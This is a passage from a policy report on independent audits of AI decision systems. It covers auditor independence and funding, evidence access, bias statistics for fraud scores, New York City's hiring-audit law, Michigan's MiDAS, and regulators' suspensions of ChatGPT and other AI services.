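Kalkar and colleagues base the fund partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies. The comparison is only partly apt because companies pay a compulsory fee to support the PCAOB but still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but nobody has yet shown that a pooled fund can buy good AI audits.

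| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private audit | The company | The company | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
| Skilled-person review | The regulator, or the company | The company | The regulator must decide on each case |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool at a fixed fee | It needs many similar auditors |
| Pooled fund | A separate administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | It needs a new institution, and bidding takes time |

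A small country probably doesn't need the full pooled fund. Its regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, pick one at random from those available, and bill the vendor a fixed fee. The fee has to cover a proper audit. If the regulator sets it at €5,000 for work that costs €30,000, the auditor will have to skip some of the work even if it has no reason to please the vendor.

Voluntary funding is a weaker option. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take back the money already in the trust, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

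### Advice, job moves and long relationships

An auditor can also depend on its client for other work. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many of those services to the public companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

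An auditor that sold a vendor a fix for a biased hiring filter would later have to judge its own work. It would also have a reason to find faults that it knew how to repair. A ban on auditors selling repairs to the vendors they audit should cover the auditor's whole corporate group, since otherwise a sister company could sell the repairs. The ban should still let an auditor explain a fault clearly enough for the vendor to fix it.

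Staff moves between auditors, vendors and regulators create another risk. In the US, former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG helped it find out which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced models, recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between industry and auditing.

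Long cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit auditors when there are few experts. An engineer might never join an audit firm if she could not work for any AI company for three years after leaving it. A one- or two-year ban on working for companies she has audited would deal with most of the risk and still let her work for others. She should also not audit a company in which she or a close relative owns shares.

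Some countries limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act did not include it. Rotation can reduce personal loyalty, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, because the next auditor also wanted to please the plants that might hire it.

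### The audits that large platforms buy

The EU's Digital Services Act lets companies choose their own auditors, subject to independence rules. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result.

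The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used a specialist AI firm, Holistic AI. The auditors gave a separate opinion on each legal duty. They concluded that platforms met many of their duties but also reported failures, so they were willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

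Before the Act passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that platforms could capture their auditors, because a few very rich clients would dominate the market. Critics of the published reports say that auditors relied heavily on the companies' own benchmarks and often checked whether a procedure existed rather than whether it protected anyone. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although the public had most reason to want an opinion on those duties.

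Defenders of the audits can reply that nobody had audited these duties before and that detailed methods were not yet available. The audits also made companies document their controls. After a report that is not fully positive, a platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not, which is a useful requirement even if the audit was mediocre.

An auditor that issues a negative opinion may still leave out violations it should report. Auditors in Gujarat reported some violations while hiding many others. The Commission could measure the problem by having someone else repeat 20 randomly chosen audits that ended in positive opinions. Until it does something like this, legislators should not treat Article 37 as proof that audits by client-selected auditors work for AI.

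### Showing that an auditor is competent

Independence is not much use if an auditor can't test the system, so Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to qualify for defined categories of work, as notified bodies do under the AI Act. If no single firm has all the skills an audit needs, several could work together, with one of them responsible for the result.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI. It requires these organisations to be impartial, and it adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies, including on the competence of audit teams. A regulator can use it to reject audit firms with poor procedures or unqualified staff.

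But accreditation under the standard does not show that a firm can test an AI system. The standard also lets the audited company choose and pay the certifier, so accreditation does not remove the main conflict of interest.

Regulators also have too few people to accredit. Kalkar and colleagues found that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for certifying individual AI evaluators. They suggest starting with what an overseer can already check, such as technical skills, sector knowledge and quality control, and adding requirements as testing methods improve.

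Independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. Suppose a country has ten firms that audit AI, and four understand medical imaging. If one of the four advised a scanner's manufacturer last year and another belongs to a group that helped build the scanner's software, only two can audit it, and both may be busy. Countries can enlarge the pool by accepting foreign auditors, paying universities to do some of the testing, and having a public team take the cases that no firm can. Better pay may also help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the fixed-fee system than the researchers could use.

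### Rechecking finished audits

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's finished audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They mostly chose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these were experienced professionals in an old and closely regulated industry, and new auditors of AI systems are unlikely to do better without similar inspections.

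Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Kalkar and colleagues would have the overseer review a mix of randomly selected audits, high-stakes audits and audits that prompted credible complaints. The random selection is essential for estimating how often audits are bad.

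The less often an overseer rechecks audits, the larger the penalties need to be. Suppose an auditor saves €20,000 by skipping tests. If the overseer rechecks one audit in five and has an 80% chance of spotting the shortcut, the auditor has a 16% chance of getting caught. The penalty must then exceed €125,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable. If the overseer rechecks only one audit in fifty, the penalty must exceed €1.25 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. Frequent checks with moderate penalties are therefore more realistic.

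The overseer can also test auditors by planting faults. It could build a hiring filter with a known bias and send it to several auditors as an ordinary job. Because the overseer knows the right answer in advance, it doesn't have to decide whether two honest auditors merely disagreed. Planting a fault is much easier in software than in a factory. The test should also include a few faultless systems, since an auditor could otherwise do well by failing everything.

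Penalties for auditors should increase in steps. Kalkar and colleagues would give auditors a deadline to correct minor problems, make them repeat unsupported work at their own expense, and pause new assignments after serious or repeated failures. The last step is to revoke the auditor's licence. Regulators may hesitate to do this if the firm is one of only three in the country, so they should also be able to withdraw a firm's permission to audit one type of system or bar an individual auditor.

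### Making auditors liable

PIP's victims sued TÜV partly because PIP had gone bankrupt and could not pay them. PIP's insurance paid out at most €3 million. This came to about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, which comes to about €39 million.

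In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that a notified body with signs of a breach must check the devices or the purchase records, or make surprise visits. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, 13 years after the authorities discovered the PIP breast implant fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) pointed out that the lower appeal courts had reached very different decisions. The outcome also depends on the country, because the Court of Justice of the European Union left the conditions for liability largely to national law.

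Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but a lawsuit can take 13 years, which makes it a poor substitute for supervision. Unlimited liability could also scare off small audit firms or make them refuse to audit difficult systems. A sensible law would make auditors liable for careless work, require them to carry insurance, and list a few checks they must always make. An auditor who made those checks and still missed a well-hidden fraud would have a good defence.

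### Grading an audit's independence

Laws usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. A proposal for AI agents, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026), instead grades an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects, and the lowest of the three is the overall grade.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | Another team in the same reporting line does the audit | The audited company pays an outside organisation | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
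| Shared technology | Same AI model, tools and hosting | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Different model, vendor and tools | No shared AI components |
| Evidence | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records that reveal later changes | Records from secure hardware that the provider cannot secretly fabricate |

The row on shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI. If a hiring assistant and the auditor's tool run on the same model, both may miss the same fault. Adding more tools may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Under their rule, even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it used the audited company's model to examine the agent's own account of its work.

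Using the lowest grade as the overall grade stops an auditor from hiding a serious weakness behind good marks elsewhere. But the three scales measure different things, and nobody knows whether a 2 on one is as good as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how many faults various audits would catch, but they chose the main inputs themselves and did not test real audits.

One of those inputs is that an outside auditor paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it detects, which looks too optimistic. Under Gujarat's old system, about 44% of readings were over the legal limit, but auditors reported only about 16% of them all as over. They therefore disclosed at most about a third of the violations, although some auditors may never have taken the readings. AI auditors may well be more honest, but the 90% figure needs evidence.

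The proposal's provisional minimum for high-risk systems is a 2 in each respect, so an auditor that the vendor chooses and pays would qualify. For systems such as hiring filters and fraud scores, whose victims rarely find out they were harmed, legislators should require a 3 for control of the auditor. This would take a law that stops vendors from choosing their own auditors, but no new technology.

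## Deciding what auditors may see and what counts as proof

A law on audits has to define what the auditor may see, because even an auditor that a regulator picks and pays cannot find a fault if it never receives the evidence of it. The law also has to define how strong the evidence must be before the auditor can call a system faulty, since a small or badly chosen sample can make a biased system look fair.

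### What each kind of access can reveal

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as test reports and instructions | What the provider claims, and which tests it ran or skipped | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries to the running system | How the output changes when one input changes, such as the sex on a CV | How the system treats the real mix of people, or what staff do with its output |
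| Logs and outcomes | Whom the system flagged or rejected, and what happened to them | Why it did so, or whether it was right about people nobody checked |
| Training data | Missing groups, biased past decisions, and inputs that stand in for ethnicity | What the finished system does with them |
| Source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Hidden rules and undisclosed inputs | The effect on people |
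| Staff interviews | Known faults that nobody wrote down, and how far staff rely on the score | Anything the staff don't know or won't admit |

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs without seeing the code, for example by submitting paired CVs to a hiring filter. *Data Patching* (2026) traces the method to civil-rights research on housing and employment. It works less well on a fraud score that runs inside a welfare office, because the auditor can invent claimants but can't easily tell whether they resemble the real ones.

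The system may also behave differently during the test. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) warns that an organisation might withhold information or temporarily adjust a system to trick the auditor. One defence is for the auditor to rerun last month's real applications from the logs and check whether the new scores match the logged ones.

How useful code and weights are to an auditor depends on the kind of system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a tool in Idaho's Medicaid programme. The court made the state disclose the training data, the weight on each variable, and each participant's inputs and outputs. It also ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly. The tool was a weighted formula, so anyone with the weights could recalculate a score by hand. A large neural network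 has billions of weights, and an auditor would learn very little from reading them about whom it ranks low.

The developer knows how it built the system, while the deployer knows what happened in use if it kept records. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects evidence of what happened in use. For a hiring filter, the developer has the training data, but only the employer knows who got an interview. A right of access that covers only the developer would therefore miss much of the evidence about harm. Kalkar and colleagues also want developers to be required to share information with auditors who are examining a customer's system.

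For systems that make or shape decisions about people, access to logs and outcomes is probably the best value for money. Most auditors could sensibly leave source code until last, as EU authorities must.

### Protecting secrets without hiding faults

A vendor may reasonably fear that an auditor will leak its methods to a rival, or that a thief will steal them from the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would combine binding confidentiality duties with controlled environments that limit what an auditor can copy and keep. The body that licenses auditors would check their security beforehand, and an auditor that mishandled secrets could lose its licence.

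Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The AI summaries are riskier, because the auditor can't see what they leave out. The auditor itself would at least need to choose the summarising tool and the questions put to it.

In a welfare office, most of the confidential information is about claimants, so the auditor can work on the agency's premises, use records with the names removed, and take away only totals.

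Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a company that objects to an access request must propose an alternative, such as a sample instead of a full data set. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large platforms. The arbitrator needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, or a company could use the procedure to delay the audit for months.

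Secrecy also affects who can read the results. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the audited company, the body that oversees auditors and, when action is needed, a regulator or court. An employer would learn how a hiring filter performed on its own applicants without learning the vendor's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits.

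Other industries already allow this kind of access. Davis and colleagues cite a shared international audit programme for medical devices that gives the authorities full access to the systems under audit, even though device makers also have valuable secrets.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one auditor checked everything and the other took the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company that develops the most advanced models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company, including its decision-making and security. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large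 enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend that all such developers start there. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and a review of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

The levels don't suit a hiring filter or a fraud score very well, because they combine depth of checking with breadth across the company. Breadth makes sense for a leading AI developer, whose model could do harm through theft or internal use before anyone buys it. A fraud score does its harm in the office that uses it, so its auditor needs to examine that one system and the office's records closely, and has little reason to study how the vendor is governed.

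Ordinary systems can also be much easier to check. If a fraud score runs on a single server, the auditor can copy the system, run it on the agency's records using the auditor's own computer, and compare the results with the logs. This would come close to ruling out deception, but only about whether that version produced those scores. The same check would be harder for a filter that calls another company's model over the internet, because that model could change overnight.

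A regulator could use the underlying idea without the four levels. For each finding, the auditor would state whether it had accepted the company's account, tested data the company had selected, or collected the data itself.

### The order of an audit

The steps below draw mostly on Kalkar and colleagues.

1. Scope. The auditor writes down the question, the version of the system, its purpose, the people it affects and the evidence needed. The plan goes on record before testing begins, and the auditor must justify any later change.
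2. Criteria. The auditor fixes what will count as a fault, for example a difference of more than three percentage points between two groups' rates of wrongful fraud flags. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set these measures instead of just confirming the company's choice.
3. Tests. The auditor runs the planned tests. If something unexpected turns up, it can investigate further, but it reports those results separately.
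4. Findings. Each conclusion comes with its evidence, its uncertainty and a list of what the auditor could not test. For each serious fault, the report describes what would show that the company had fixed it.
5. Reply. The company can correct factual errors, fix the fault or dispute the finding with reasons, but it can't rewrite the conclusion. A separate panel of auditors reviews technical disputes, and any disagreement that remains stays on the record.
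6. Retest. The auditor tests the corrected version and checks that the repair hasn't caused a new fault. A change that protects one group from wrongful flags might increase them in another.

The result should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when its key assumptions stop holding. For a fraud score, that could happen when the vendor retrains the model or parliament changes the benefit rules.

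Few published audits follow anything close to this procedure. Among the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and more than half don't clearly define who the auditor is. The documents aim to assess 33 different qualities, from technical performance to trust. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

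The documents are mostly proposals for one narrow kind of audit, and the searches ended in November 2024, so they are weak evidence about working auditors today. But Davis and colleagues' explanation, that insiders do much of the auditing because they can reach the data and the model, probably applies more widely. One outside team that audited the hiring platform Pymetrics could cover only one product because it lacked access to the others.

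### A fraud score that flags 12% and 6%

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a benefits-fraud score wrongly flags honest people in group A more often than in group B. The auditor first has to identify honest people in both groups. The agency investigates mainly the claimants whom the score has flagged, so its files contain little evidence about whether the others are honest. The auditor therefore draws claimants at random from both groups, and caseworkers check their claims without seeing the scores. The auditor then looks up what share of the honest claimants in each group the score had flagged.

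With 500 honest claimants from each group, the auditor finds that the score flagged 60 in group A (12%) and 30 in group B (6%). The gap is six percentage points, but another sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the gap tends to vary between samples:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. Here the interval runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. With only 100 people per group, the standard error rises to 4 points and the interval widens to about −2 to 14 points. A negative gap would mean group B fared worse.

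| Honest claimants per group | Wrongly flagged in A and B | 95% interval for the gap | What the result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 and 30 | 2.5 to 9.5 points | A finding that the score wrongly flags group A more often, and a demand that the agency justify or correct it |
| 100 | 12 and 6 | −2 to 14 points | No finding either way, and a larger sample |

The smaller sample does not rule out a gap between the groups. If the true gap is six points, an auditor with 100 people per group will miss it about two times in three. With 500 per group, the auditor would miss it less than one time in ten. An agency that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to hand over few records.

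Even the larger sample leaves the size of the gap uncertain, and a gap of 2.5 points is much less serious than one of 9.5. Measuring the gap to within two points would take about 1,600 honest claimants per group. The standard of proof that the law sets for a stop order determines whether any of these results is enough to stop the system.

The auditor should also name the groups in advance. If it compared 20 pairs of groups that the score treated identically, on average one pair would show an apparent gap by chance.

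The choice of measure matters just as much. US enforcement agencies use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The fraud score correctly leaves alone 88% of honest people in group A and 94% in group B. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. If the auditor compares wrongful flags instead, group A's rate is 12%, double group B's 6%. Both calculations are correct, and an agency that could choose between them after seeing the results would surely choose the first.

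A third measure is the share of flagged people who are innocent. Suppose group A has 1,000 claimants, of whom 30 are committing fraud, and the score flags 20 of them. It also flags 12% of the 970 honest claimants, or about 116 people. So 116 of the 136 people flagged, or 85%, are innocent. A minister who sees only the 12% error rate may find it tolerable.

None of these measures settles whether the score is unlawful. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. A court will usually want to know whether the gap affects a group that the law protects, whether the agency had a good reason for the inputs it used, and whether a fairer method would have caught as much fraud.

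The gap may exist because more people in group A have irregular earnings and the score treats sudden changes in income as suspicious. The agency would still have to explain why it didn't average earnings over several months. Even if the score wrongly flagged 12% of people in every group, the agency could still break the rules on fair procedure if it cut people's benefits without first giving them a chance to respond.

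### New York lets employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares groups by race and sex using an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

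The duty applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether any of these conditions is met, so two companies could use the same tool and reach opposite answers, and an outsider could not check either one.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required documents at 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an employer has no visible documents, the public cannot tell whether it used no such tool or broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

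The published audits may also overrepresent tools with favorable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a discrimination lawsuit that relied on it could cost far more than the fines, which Wright and colleagues calculate at no more than $547,500 a year.

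Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits, and the results looked less favorable. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so even the good results are hard to trust.

For example, suppose a filter advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the filter rejected them, the women's rate falls to 40 in 150 and the ratio to 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts all the missing applicants in one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

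Some audits did not use real applicants. The law allows invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer can also rely on data pooled from other companies, even if it has little or none of its own. These practices were possible partly because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

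The city's enforcement did not make up for any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The responsible department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they rang the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

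The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who is interested in algorithmic decisions and can issue subpoenas. Better enforcement will help more with bad audits and missing notices than with employers that claim to be outside the law, because whether the law applies still depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

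A better law would cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, whatever weight the recruiter gives it. An employer claiming an exemption would have to file its reasons with the regulator. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits, which would stop employers from quietly replacing an old report. Governments' own use of AI needs the same scrutiny. A separate audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

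### Michigan's auditor could not get usable data

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases, and sent multiple-choice questionnaires to people whose records didn't match. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the agency accused more than 40,000 people in the first two years and demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid them.

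State reviewers later examined about 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. They didn't need the source code, because they were checking the outcomes of finished cases. In 2024, the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 claimants for $20 million.

The state's Auditor General had much more trouble getting data from the agency. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Escher, Banovic and Green, which found that the agency depended on its outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests. The agency failed to give the auditor credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. The Auditor General was independent and had good reason to investigate, but its access to data depended on the agency's arrangements with a contractor.

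When public bodies buy a system, they can make sure that auditors will be able to get its records. The contract should require the vendor to keep logs in a standard format and export them within, say, ten days of an auditor's request, at no extra charge. The agency should test the export before the system goes live, because if the system doesn't keep the right records, auditors can't recover them later, whatever their legal powers.

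### When a refusal is a finding

If an auditor can report only a pass or a fail, a company that expects a bad result tends to do better by withholding data, because the auditor can't prove a fault without it. Kalkar and colleagues would remove this advantage by making "insufficient evidence" a valid result. The report would state what the auditor requested, what it received and which questions it therefore could not answer.

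If a system needs a certificate before use, insufficient evidence on an important point should mean no certificate. If the system is already in use, the regulator could set a deadline for the missing data and, if the company misses it, presume against the company on that point until it supplies the data. The presumption should be narrow. A vendor's refusal to release its logs does not prove that its filter discriminates against women, and the auditor should not report that it does.

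The law should also distinguish a company that refuses to provide data from one that never had them. The first may deserve a fine, while the second needs an order to start keeping records. If a supplier holds the data, the order should extend to the supplier. The people the system scores face the same uncertainty in each case. Until a welfare agency can produce the evidence, the law could reasonably require it to keep paying claimants flagged by the score, unless a caseworker finds independent grounds to stop.

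## What past suspensions achieved and where they failed

Regulators have stopped AI systems within days or weeks when a data leak, a crash or a large number of abusive images made the news, but systems that wronged welfare claimants ran for years. The table lists eight of the best-known cases.

| System | From alert to stop | Legal basis | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 10 days from a data leak | Data protection law | Access from Italy | Access returned after 29 days, with seven changes |
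| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | 2 days from the authority's first questions | Data protection law | Use of Italians' data, at least on paper | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | 15 days from the regulator's first questions | Advice under data protection law | New downloads | Downloads resumed after about 10 weeks |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | About two weeks from the spread of abusive images | Communications law | Access through local internet providers | Access returned after 22 days |
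| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | 8 days from the regulator's first notice | Communications law | Access through local internet providers | Access returned after 12 days |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | 22 days from a crash | Vehicle permits | Driverless cars on public roads | Cruise never resumed driverless service there |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Almost two years from the lawsuit | Human rights law | The whole scheme | The government did not appeal |
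| Robodebt, Australia, 2019 | Nearly three years from a wave of complaints | Social security law, in court | Debts based only on averaged income | Refunds and compensation |

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often suspensions work. A vendor that fixes its hiring filter after a phone call from a regulator will rarely announce it, and journalists write more about global chatbots than about software in a benefits office. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of the companion chatbot Replika to stop using Italians' data. That order drew far less attention than the one against ChatGPT eight weeks later. It is also hard to tell what would have happened without each suspension. Economists who studied the ChatGPT ban measured its effect on programmers' work, not the harm it prevented.

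### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, without needing a complaint, according to its later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March, the authority's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

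The president acted alone, under an emergency procedure. According to Il Foglio (2023), the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board did so on 8 April. This procedure sensibly combines speed with a check, because one person can act overnight but needs colleagues' support to keep a system off the market for long.

The legal power came from Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on the processing of personal data, including a ban. The article doesn't mention AI, but a chatbot can't answer its users without processing their data, so a ban on processing often works as a ban on the system. A company that disobeys can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

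A data protection authority must base a suspension order on data protection law, even if the public is worried about something else. The order usually applies to whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a hiring filter is normally the employer. Stopping one product at 200 firms might therefore take 200 orders.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded. The authority had not set up its own technical block, so how quickly the service stopped depended on OpenAI's willingness to obey. Other products built on OpenAI's models, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, kept working.

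The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models;
- show that notice to Italian users before they signed up or returned;
- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
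- give users a similar way to object, if OpenAI relied on its own "legitimate interest" to train on their conversations;
- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

The authority could check most of the seven requirements by opening the website. It also told OpenAI in advance that it would suspend the ban once all seven were met. The legal reason, according to the accompanying press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), was that the changes would remove the urgency that justified the ban.

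ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 17 days after the authority set its conditions. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had extended some of the new information to people outside Europe, so a national order lasting four weeks changed the product in other countries too.

The suspension left the harder problems unresolved. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for the data it had already used in training. The age check relied on users telling the truth. ChatGPT could still make false statements about people, since the authority had accepted that OpenAI might be unable to correct them.

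The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign, agreed with the authority, by 15 May, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. The authority later fined OpenAI, partly for failures on both the campaign and age verification. A court annulled that decision without examining whether the allegations were true. If the authority was right, OpenAI met the conditions for returning to the Italian market but fell short on those due after its return.

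### What the ban cost Italian programmers

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the ban as a natural experiment. It draws on the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares the change in activity after the ban among users in Italy with the change among users in Austria, France and Spain. The comparison covers four working days before the ban and four after it, and stops before the Easter holiday.

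A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found no significant overall effect on how much Italian programmers produced. But the chance that a user would close an issue, such as a bug report, on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code.

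Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not easily spot, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted these beginners. The effect shrank later in the week, perhaps because people found ways to use ChatGPT again.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more alarming result, a fall in output of around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure was for software releases, which only about 2.4% of users made on a given day, and applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so citing the 50% figure as the ban's effect on output would now be a mistake.

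A third paper, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found moderate harm. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the paper's measure of productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

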